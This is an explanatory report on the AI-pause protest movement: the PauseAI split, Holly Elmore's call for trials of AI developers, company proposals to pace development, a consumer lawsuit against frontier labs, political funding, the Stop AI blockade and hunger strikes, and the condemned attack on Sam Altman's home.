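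Shapira then asked Elmore why she had not called him out. He uses and praises Anthropic's coding tool, and owns shares in Google. Elmore said that investing in AI companies was "morally corrupting", but thought his programme did less than Mowshowitz's blog to promote new models. When he suggested that their friendship might be protecting him, she accepted that it could be. She also admitted that she says many things more angrily than she needs to. One difficulty with moral condemnation as a tactic is that almost everyone in this small field has some tie to the companies, so a critic has to decide which ties to condemn, and friendship can easily affect the decision.

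Critics doubt that abrasive condemnation works. Elmore came to AI from animal welfare, and one commenter had the impression that the tactic had achieved little there. Others think she picks the wrong targets. In an argument on an effective altruist forum, she accused a critic of threatening not to care about AI risk. Another participant pointed out that the critic had helped one of Elmore's colleagues make the case for lobbying Congress.

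Some people have also complained about how Elmore treats individuals. One AI safety worker alleged a pattern of harassment and said that Elmore had compared them to a defender of slavery after a joke about AI companies. A reader of the exchange replied that the remark had not looked like a joke and that Elmore's first interpretation was reasonable. Another commenter alleged that Elmore had implied, without good grounds, that someone on X was encouraging violence.

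Elmore says she expelled the founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. She and Fournes disagree about whether people who oppose violence should still treat working for an AI company as a personal disgrace.

### The dispute over "Nuremberg" trials

The sharpest argument concerned Elmore's prediction that AI developers will one day stand trial. The title of *Holly's basilisk* refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help create it. Elmore reverses the threat. She imagines a disaster terrible enough to make governments halt AI but small enough for most people to survive. She writes that the survivors will want to punish those responsible, perhaps in "the Berkeley trials".

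She anticipates the objection that building superintelligence is legal. She points out that defendants at Nuremberg also argued that there could be no crime without a law, and the Allies tried them for crimes against humanity anyway. She thinks the companies have been providing evidence for their own prosecution by warning of catastrophe while building ever stronger systems, and by asking for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

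When Shapira pressed her on how literally she meant this, Elmore said it would be just to jail people who knowingly impose such a risk on everyone else. She ruled out vigilante justice, did not advocate the death penalty, and wanted an international court to represent everyone who had been harmed. She also thought prosecutors might drop jail sentences in exchange for help with safety. Above all, she hoped the idea would persuade people to leave their jobs now.

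Shapira was not convinced. He said that legislators can ban the work and punish anyone who continues if they come to see the danger, and that the threat of trials will not help if they never do. Others objected that the US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time.

One defender of the idea offered a more modest version that avoids this problem, in which prosecutors could use existing offences, such as reckless endangerment, and the courts could decide whether they apply. The defender suggested OpenAI's responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face as a possible case. They also denied that calling for trials is a call for violence, arguing that courts exist so that people do not take revenge themselves. This answers the charge of incitement well but is a weaker defence of the Nuremberg comparison, because Elmore chose Nuremberg as an example of a court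 that applied new law to old acts, and because the name suggests executions to many people.

The strategic objections to threatening AI company staff with prosecution are more serious. People fight hardest when they see no way out, which is why writers on war often advise leaving an enemy a line of retreat. An AI executive who expects to go to prison after a pause has a strong personal reason to prevent one. The threat also covers safety researchers, whose papers campaigners show to politicians. Those researchers may be less willing to help people who want to put them on trial.

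Elmore's willingness to trade leniency for cooperation partly answers this. But the bargain would come after a disaster, and she has promised nothing to employees who resign before one. If the aim is to persuade people to leave, promising leniency to those who do would probably work better than a general threat.

### Support for the break, but not for the reasons

Many commenters on PauseAI's email thought the organisation was right to separate from PauseAI US but disliked its explanation. Yudkowsky wrote that PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut ties. Another commenter asked whether he endorsed the stated reasons. He replied that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic" to separate, and would probably change the organisation's name to do it, but that he was not endorsing every paragraph.

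The groups had practical reasons to separate. Because they shared a name, people held each responsible for what the other did. One British supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI because they assumed it approved of Elmore's posts, and they did not see how such hostility could lead to a treaty. Donors had similar worries. These supporters thought separating would help even if Elmore was right about the companies, because two organisations with different methods could stop apologising for each other.

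The stated principle was much less popular. Several commenters thought it absurd to call criticism of someone's character a form of violence. People have to judge whether Altman or Amodei will keep a promise, and past behaviour is the best evidence they have. A rule against drawing conclusions from it would mostly protect the most powerful people. Others said Elmore's real fault was making unfair judgements, and that the remedy was to make fair ones.

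Some readers also disliked the phrase "bring to the table". They thought a popular movement should want governments to restrain the companies, not give executives a special place in the negotiations. Another reader thought Fournes probably did not mean a negotiating table, or executives such as Altman. *Respectful dialogue* does list industry, along with citizens, civil society and politicians, among the "stakeholders" PauseAI wants to include.

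A few commenters guessed at other motives. One said that a large funder had refused to support PauseAI because the funder excluded advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, and that this had made the group too anxious about offending donors. Such anxiety would explain why Fournes chose the language of nonviolence, but so would a sincere belief in nonviolence.

The most workable suggestion was to separate what an organisation says from what its members say. An organisation would make only claims it can document, such as that a company weakened a safety policy, while individuals could say whom they distrust. This would keep personal judgements from becoming the organisation's position without requiring members to hide them. It would not have satisfied Elmore, who regards her posts as representing PauseAI US.

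Up to 5 September, Elmore had not presented any post on her Substack as a reply to the email. That day she published an interview with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who does not support a general pause but thinks OpenAI should be paused because nobody can trust it. Even people who reject PauseAI's main demand may agree with Elmore about a particular company.

### When the companies asked to slow down

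The dispute over individuals soon became harder to settle because people inside the companies had begun asking for restraint. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. The letter is some evidence that staff can press for government action while keeping their jobs. But it asked only for the means to slow down and did not ask the signers' employers to stop.

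Company leaders went further in September, in the days after Coxon's resignation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the most detailed plan, described in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press story. He wanted frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could watch safety practices from the inside. He also asked for government regulation and coordination between companies, with help from the United States and other democracies. He wanted these democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments too, but admitted that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

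Altman supported "pacing" but said it did not mean stopping. He wrote that progress would still be rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed Amodei's September call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and President Trump rejected one, according to IBTimes UK's *Three AI Titans, One Terrifying Warning* (2026).

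Amodei turned his plan into proposals for legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block a risky training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

#### Those who saw an opening

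In an excited post headed "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything", Fournes wrote that events since Coxon's resignation had given the movement a chance it might not get again. He urged people working in AI safety to set aside their other tasks for a few days and brief politicians and journalists, including conservative ones. PauseAI had already presented Altman, Amodei and Musk as sharing its concern, so it could treat their new statements as support for its message.

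But Fournes wanted Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and he wanted Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, to convene a summit for that purpose. He did not ask anyone to support the companies' plans, and he wrote that the world could not let "unaccountable US tech giants" put everyone at risk. He sees no conflict between speaking respectfully about company leaders and trying to take the decision away from them.

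#### Those for whom it was too little

Amodei's plan is weaker than the open-ended halt that PauseAI and MIRI demand. It would let a company carry on after passing its tests and waiting three months. Testers could also miss something, which matters more to people who think a single failure could be fatal.

The short wait does have a political advantage. If the American lead over China is about six months, as MIRI's researchers estimated, one 90-day wait would use up only about half of it, so Washington could try it without China's agreement. But it could not do this for every new model unless China also slowed down.

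Amodei accepts one of the things many campaigners want, that the government should have the power to stop a training run before it starts. A campaigner could support that power and then argue for using it far more often than Amodei would. The risk is that Congress would pass the mild version and consider the matter settled. Leicht had the same worry about movements that win a law that sounds strict, and it applies equally to laws proposed by companies.

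#### Those who saw self-interest

In *Statement* (Common Dreams, 14 September 2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future urged people to distrust AI companies' leaders but to believe that the danger is real. The group observed that "doomerism" was becoming mainstream and that these leaders had sharpened their rhetoric. In its view, people can believe AI is dangerous without letting its makers write the rules.

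Elmore had reached a similar conclusion before the September calls. She told Shapira that when Trump and Xi discussed working together on guardrails, Anthropic should have welcomed the chance to pause, since it had always said it had to continue because of competition with China. It did not, which suggested to her that the explanation was an excuse.

Supporters of rapid development also accuse the companies of self-interest. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks and Fight for the Future want very different things from government, but both distrust a company that proposes its own regulation.

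The suspicion that large AI companies support regulation for their own advantage is reasonable, since they can afford evaluators and legal departments that a start-up cannot. But a company's motive for supporting a rule does not determine whether the rule is good. A law that let officials stop Anthropic's next training run would bind Anthropic whatever its leaders had hoped to gain. Campaigners can also watch what a company does before any law requires it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside assessors, but it can also ask them to delay publication. Both companies gave up some secrecy and control through these steps, but the steps did not commit either company to delay training a model.

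### Turning the warnings into a lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

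The suit uses the same material as Elmore's essay. Elmore thinks the companies' statements could one day help convict individuals, perhaps under laws that do not yet exist. The nonprofits are already using such statements against companies under existing law, and they want a court order rather than prison sentences. Their approach is compatible with PauseAI's rule because nobody has to show that Amodei or Altman is a bad person. A judge would only have to consider what the companies are doing and what their leaders have said about the risk.

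The companies' warnings about AI are still not admissions of wrongdoing. The companies can reply that they gave them to obtain safety rules, and that a court should not punish candour. They can also say that Congress, not a judge applying state consumer law, should decide whether the country builds frontier AI. The nonprofits' best answer is that consumer law has never let a business sell something dangerous merely because it was honest about the danger.

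If the suit made progress, it could also make executives less willing to talk about the risk. Lawyers would have good reason to tell them to stop mentioning extinction, and a company that had always played down the risk would have less to explain in court than one that had been frank. Campaigners who rely on insiders' warnings might then have fewer to cite. Employees who publish warnings under their own names, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did, could come under similar pressure from their employers.

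### Company money in AI politics

Distrust of the companies also affects whose money opponents will accept. Donors to Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates.

By the summer of 2026, Silicon Valley was spending on more than one side of the debate over AI regulation. IBTimes' *The Fight Over AI Regulation Is Now Happening Inside The Industry Itself* (2026) reported in July that AI-linked political organisations had spent tens of millions of dollars in congressional primaries, and that Silicon Valley groups were promoting competing approaches to federal and state oversight. In October, Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) described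 committees that support AI safety as a major funding force in the midterm elections. Leading the Future and Building the Future, a newer committee that supports data centres, had both just reported no new donations for the quarter, although Building the Future had recently spent $400,000 on a candidate in South Carolina.

Industry money that supports regulation is more awkward for campaigners than industry money that opposes it. It can help elect legislators who will vote for safety rules, but it also lets opponents say that one group of AI companies is using the law against another, a charge close to the one Sacks made against Amodei. A candidate who wins with such help may feel free to support testing and disclosure but hesitate to support a pause that would hurt the donors.

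The most organised refusal is Bleeding the Future, a campaign started by the people behind the QuitGPT boycott. It asks politicians to pledge to reject one super PAC, Leading the Future. More than 50 grassroots organisations have joined, including Sunrise, Indivisible and End Citizens United. The campaign accuses the super PAC of seeking legal immunity for companies whose AI causes harm, and of running a fake account on X to frame activists as supporters of political violence.

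The pledge covers only one committee, Leading the Future, so a politician could sign it and still welcome help from another with links to the AI industry. Because super PACs spend independently of candidates, Leading the Future can also still buy advertisements supporting a politician who has signed. The politician can disown that support, which may be enough if voters dislike the committee. The campaign's stated aim is to make the committee's name "toxic".

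PauseAI tells supporters that it has no "weird incentives", such as a stake in an AI company, and is therefore free to say what it believes. That does not settle whether the group would take a donation from an Anthropic employee who agreed with it. The question matters because PauseAI is short of money, and some of the people most likely to fund work on extinction risk made their money in AI. Elmore thinks that holding AI shares corrupts people, so she would probably be wary of such donors.

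It is also hard to say which funding counts as company money. Elmore pointed out to Shapira that Holden Karnofsky, the first chief executive of what is now Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. These ties do not make Coefficient Giving's grants Anthropic's money, but a campaign that promised to take nothing from AI companies would have to decide whether to accept such grants.

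## Should protesters break the law?

Most opponents of rapid AI development keep to lawful methods such as lobbying, lawsuits and marches. Some think these are too slow, and have blocked doors or occupied offices. Violence has been rare, but two episodes have affected the whole movement: an alleged assault and threats by a founder of Stop AI in November 2025, and an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. After each, groups that forbid members to break the law had to explain that they were not involved.

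### Where the groups draw the line

Lawful protest includes rallies, marches and pickets that stay on public land. In October 2026, campaigners around the United States called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for better regulation from Congress. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers the rally they held outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law in protest, without hurting anyone. People who do it usually expect to be arrested, and may want to be, because an arrest draws attention. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

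Violence means attacking people or threatening to. Damage to property is harder to classify. Morgan (2026), on the website UnHerd, describes two activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion who sprayed chalk slogans on the windows of Meta's New York offices. The chalk endangered nobody, but a fire at an occupied house could kill a family.

PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires volunteers to obey the law, and PauseAI US has the same policy. Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on AGI, also rejects violence but encourages peaceful law-breaking. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut.

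Holly Elmore of PauseAI US describes her group's work as "democratic change through democratic means". She told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views. The group wants meetings with members of Congress, so it has an obvious reason to do this.

People who favour more disruptive protest think lawful demonstrations are too easy to ignore. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He thought campaigners put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". David Krueger, whose organisation Evitable is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, has urged people to take direct, non-violent action immediately. He said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

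### How Stop AI came out of PauseAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter had long experience of civil disobedience. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's offices to draw attention to climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He said in a video from the bridge that "civil resistance works."

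The accounts of the split agree that it was over law-breaking, which PauseAI did not allow, but not on who ended the relationship. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Morgan, who talked to Reichstadter, says that the two men bonded over civil resistance and that their shared interest led to a new group. Morgan does not mention an expulsion.

Stop AI soon began protesting against others in the AI safety camp as well. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, a murderer. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about superintelligence for years. PauseAI's rule against derogatory remarks would have prohibited the first protest even if nobody had broken the law.

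### The blockade and the trial

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Transformer reports that police arrested three people, including Reichstadter.

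Stop AI hoped to make the resulting trial about AI itself. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office handed Altman a subpoena to testify on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Stop AI announced that a jury of "normal people" would consider the extinction threat for the first time in history. The court cancelled the subpoena in December.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Courts usually expect the defendant to show that the danger was immediate and that there was no reasonable lawful alternative. Both would have been difficult for Kaufmyn to show, because most people who fear superintelligence think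 it is still some way off, and the police had offered her a lawful place to protest a few feet away.

In June 2026 the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days, but was sentenced to two weeks. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI development. This is accurate only if it means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had been booked into the same jail the previous December for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI.

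The case attracted less publicity than Stop AI wanted. About 20 supporters came to a press conference before Kaufmyn's court appearance, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn partly blamed the short notice. Her jail term attracted more publicity because it led to an interview on a national news programme. She used the interview to talk about surveillance, the war in Gaza, lost jobs and suicides as well as extinction, a much wider complaint than the one Stop AI had started with.

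### The hunger strikes

A hunger strike can be legal yet more extreme than blocking a door. On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development. A few days later, Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and Denys Sheremet joined him.

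Trazzi stopped after about a week. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to eat. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, until, he said, his body "was beginning to shut down". Amodei never responded. The strikes attracted international press coverage, which PauseAI's small pickets rarely received, but neither company changed its plans.

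### Stop AI's internal break

By the autumn of 2025, Stop AI's members were arguing about its message. Their banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All", and they had chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". A newly elected leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, wanted to talk about other harms too, because he thought people shut down when they were too frightened. Reichstadter was no longer in the group by then. Morgan reports that he left in August amid internal disputes, but Stop AI later said it had removed him.

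Kirchner apparently saw the new approach as a retreat. According to Morgan, he stormed out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI also alleged that Kirchner had tried to buy weapons. He later apologised, but the group expelled him. Soon afterwards he disappeared and missed a court date.

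Stop AI then told the police and AI companies that its co-founder Kirchner might be a danger to the companies' staff, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", but members of Stop AI told journalists they knew of no specific threat. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. His friends say he had been under great stress and feared that AI would hurt his sister.

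Stop AI published an account of what happened and restated its commitment to non-violence. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's alleged actions and said it had no affiliation with him or his group, although Transformer notes that PauseAI organised a protest with him in 2024.

Reporting Kirchner hurt Stop AI considerably, since it drew national attention to the worst moment in the group's history. It was also the responsible choice, because only the people who knew him best could have warned anyone. Stop AI has since asked members of Extinction Rebellion for advice on looking after its activists. At the end of 2025, it held a vigil at San Francisco City Hall and prayed for the protection of everyone, including people who work at AI companies.

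### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and said he wanted to burn the building and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him about an hour after the first attack. Two days later they arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near Altman's home, though Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

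The federal complaint alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to California to kill Altman. Police say they found a document on him that called for killing AI executives and investors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he faces five to 20 years in prison if convicted of the explosives charge, and up to 10 if convicted of possessing an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors have also charged him with attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

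None of these allegations had been tested at trial when he appeared in court on 8 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It also reports that the defendant's lawyer attributed his behaviour to acute psychosis, for which he was receiving treatment. The defence has called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

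Moreno-Gama had visited both PauseAI's and Stop AI's online forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined the group's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) adds that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes, and he posted nothing more.

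He was more explicit in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

Every group condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. PauseAI wished "safety and peace" to Altman and his family. Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI said its current leaders were deeply committed to non-violence, and pointed out that it had removed both founders the year before.

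The groups came under suspicion even though they had condemned the attack. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with Congress when it happened, and journalists were asking about it when she landed. She said she felt "really smeared", since the suspect had used a global Discord server that was separate from PauseAI US's own channels. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said some members were anxious about being linked to the case. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, and both had to explain how they differed and that the suspect belonged to neither.

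### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Some Silicon Valley figures responded to the attack by accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. But she told Goldman that when well-known people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicalised without anyone telling them to hurt people. She thinks the lockdown at OpenAI should have been enough of a warning.

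Her argument has some force. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may come to see an attack on one of them as self-defence. Krueger's image of a gun to everyone's head could lead to the same thought, though he used it to call for non-violent action. Émile Torres warned in 2025 that some in the safety camp might start talking about "targeted killings", and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. Later that year Torres denounced the alleged actions of a founder of Stop AI, a group Torres had supported.

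Occasionally someone in the safety camp has gone beyond warning about AI's risks and recommended a crime. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks critics too easily confuse people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He told Goldman it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He thinks ignoring their concerns is more dangerous. The Luddites objected to how employers introduced machines, and turned to violence after nobody listened.

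Campaigners' silence would also have limited effect, because AI executives have issued similar warnings themselves. Kaufmyn explained her blockade partly by quoting Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". If the danger is real, hiding it from the public to avoid provoking a few people is unlikely to protect anyone. Fear of extinction is also only one source of anger at AI companies. Fortune noted after the attack that resentment over jobs and the environment had been growing for years.

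Campaigners can still choose how certain to sound. "AI Will Kill Us All" leaves out the doubt that most researchers express, including many who are very worried. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. A confident prediction of death within two years makes slow, lawful methods look useless, while frightened listeners who hear that the risk is serious but uncertain, and that governments can reduce it, have a reason to write to a politician.

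Sizemore thinks the attack made Stop AI's work more important, because non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, but a forum is a poor substitute for a group whose members know each other. Moreno-Gama had found two organisations that offered peaceful activities, and according to Newsday (2026), his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. Elmore says Moreno-Gama never got any further towards joining PauseAI. Stop AI's moderators were right to tell him that violent talk was forbidden, but they had no contact with him afterwards. Kirchner's colleagues, by contrast, saw him in person, noticed that something was wrong and raised the alarm.

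Two cases, both apparently involving mental distress, cannot show how often warnings of extinction lead to violence or how often organised protest prevents it.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Campaigners who block doors might help or harm those who never would. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make moderates look more reasonable or draw attention to their cause, and negative if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence in particular can "bring the whole movement down".

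The classic evidence comes from *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), in which the sociologist Herbert Haines traced the outside income of seven major American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Donations to the moderate organisations rose sharply during the 1960s as parts of the movement became more militant, while the most radical groups eventually lost much of their support. Haines concluded that white donors had come to see the moderates as people they could work with. The records are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others, because televised police violence, new laws and riots in the same years could also have influenced donors.

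*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group whose tactics or demands were either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

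Stop AI is more radical than PauseAI in both its tactics and its demands. If the result carried over to AI, Stop AI's blockades might help make a pause look moderate, while its call for a permanent ban would do little. However, the participants read clear descriptions of two separate groups. If the public cannot tell the real groups apart, as Leicht fears, PauseAI would not benefit from the contrast. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read about the groups, and did not track what happens to a real movement after somebody attacks a family's home.

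In Social Change Lab's British example, Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself declared them a failure. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits them with drawing much more attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and policy changed. Energy bills were also rising steeply at the time, which would have made insulation a more urgent subject even without the blockades.

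None of this research tested protest against AI companies. Social Change Lab's 2026 trial with British adults concerned AI, but it compared messages about different harms, not lawful and unlawful tactics. The effect could also be weaker for AI than for home insulation. Insulate Britain drew attention to a policy that moderate groups were already promoting and that a government could fund on its own, whereas PauseAI needs rival governments to sign a treaty. Blocking a door in San Francisco might make PauseAI look reasonable to American voters without helping to persuade China.

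## Can left and right campaign together against AI companies?

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke on the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Both said that AI companies had too much power and needed tougher rules. But they disagreed sharply about China, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home.

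The Future of Life Institute organised the assembly. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, had said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing". They are fighting the same companies, but whether they want the same laws depends on the subject. So far they have found it easier to work together on blocking legislation than on drafting it.

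### The conservative opposition

Most conservative opponents of the AI companies support President Trump, who is close to the industry. He has generally favoured light regulation, partly on the advice of technology investors such as David Sacks, who led White House AI policy before moving to a smaller advisory role in 2026. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, thinks these men have no loyalty to Trump's voters. "All they care about is power and control and money," she said in a Washington Post report summarised in Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

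Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* programme, has a more religious objection. He opposes transhumanism because he thinks it puts human invention above God's creation. He never accepted the safety camp's view that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he found its warnings strong enough to build a popular movement on.

Humans First came out of Allen's conversations with that camp. In 2025 he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026. The Center for AI Safety also lent the group money, which it had not repaid by late summer. Kremer would not say how large the loan was.

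At first the group recruited from both left and right. Kremer led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led its left wing. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a March 2026 meeting of about 75 people, from Trump supporters to environmentalists, in a Manhattan church. Half an hour after it began, Sacks shared an essay on X attacking Humans First, which he called "a censorship power play". Elon Musk found the essay "troubling".

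A month after the church meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organisation led by Kremer. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the bipartisan version had been a great idea "in theory", but that left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working. According to Transformer, the online attacks also mattered, because Trump listened to some of the critics. Both explanations are plausible. Allen left because he wanted a nonpartisan group, and McCoy left while the progressive wing was becoming a separate organisation.

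Kremer helped organise the rally that came before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, himself a former Tea Party organiser, had recommended her for her skill at getting people to act. Her past also makes it hard for anyone to call her disloyal to Trump, but many progressives see it as a reason to stay away.

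In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. The order Trump signed a few weeks later made such reviews voluntary, but Kremer still called the order a win. In October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposes export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026).

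### Sanders and the groups that work across parties

Sanders's case against the companies is mainly about wealth and democracy. He thinks a few billionaires are making decisions that will affect every worker, and the Miami Herald reported his complaint that Congress had barely discussed those decisions. At the assembly he said lawmakers of both parties had been "asleep at the wheel" and that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative cause. He also called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", which Kremer would find it hard to repeat to her supporters.

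The two men also want different parts of government to act. Sanders wants legislation, including his bill to ban superintelligence. Bannon prefers an executive order because he expects a law to be "enormously complicated and take a while", according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). An order would be quicker but easier to reverse, while a law would need votes from both parties. Campaigners could seek an order now and a law later, though a weak order could become an excuse for doing nothing more.

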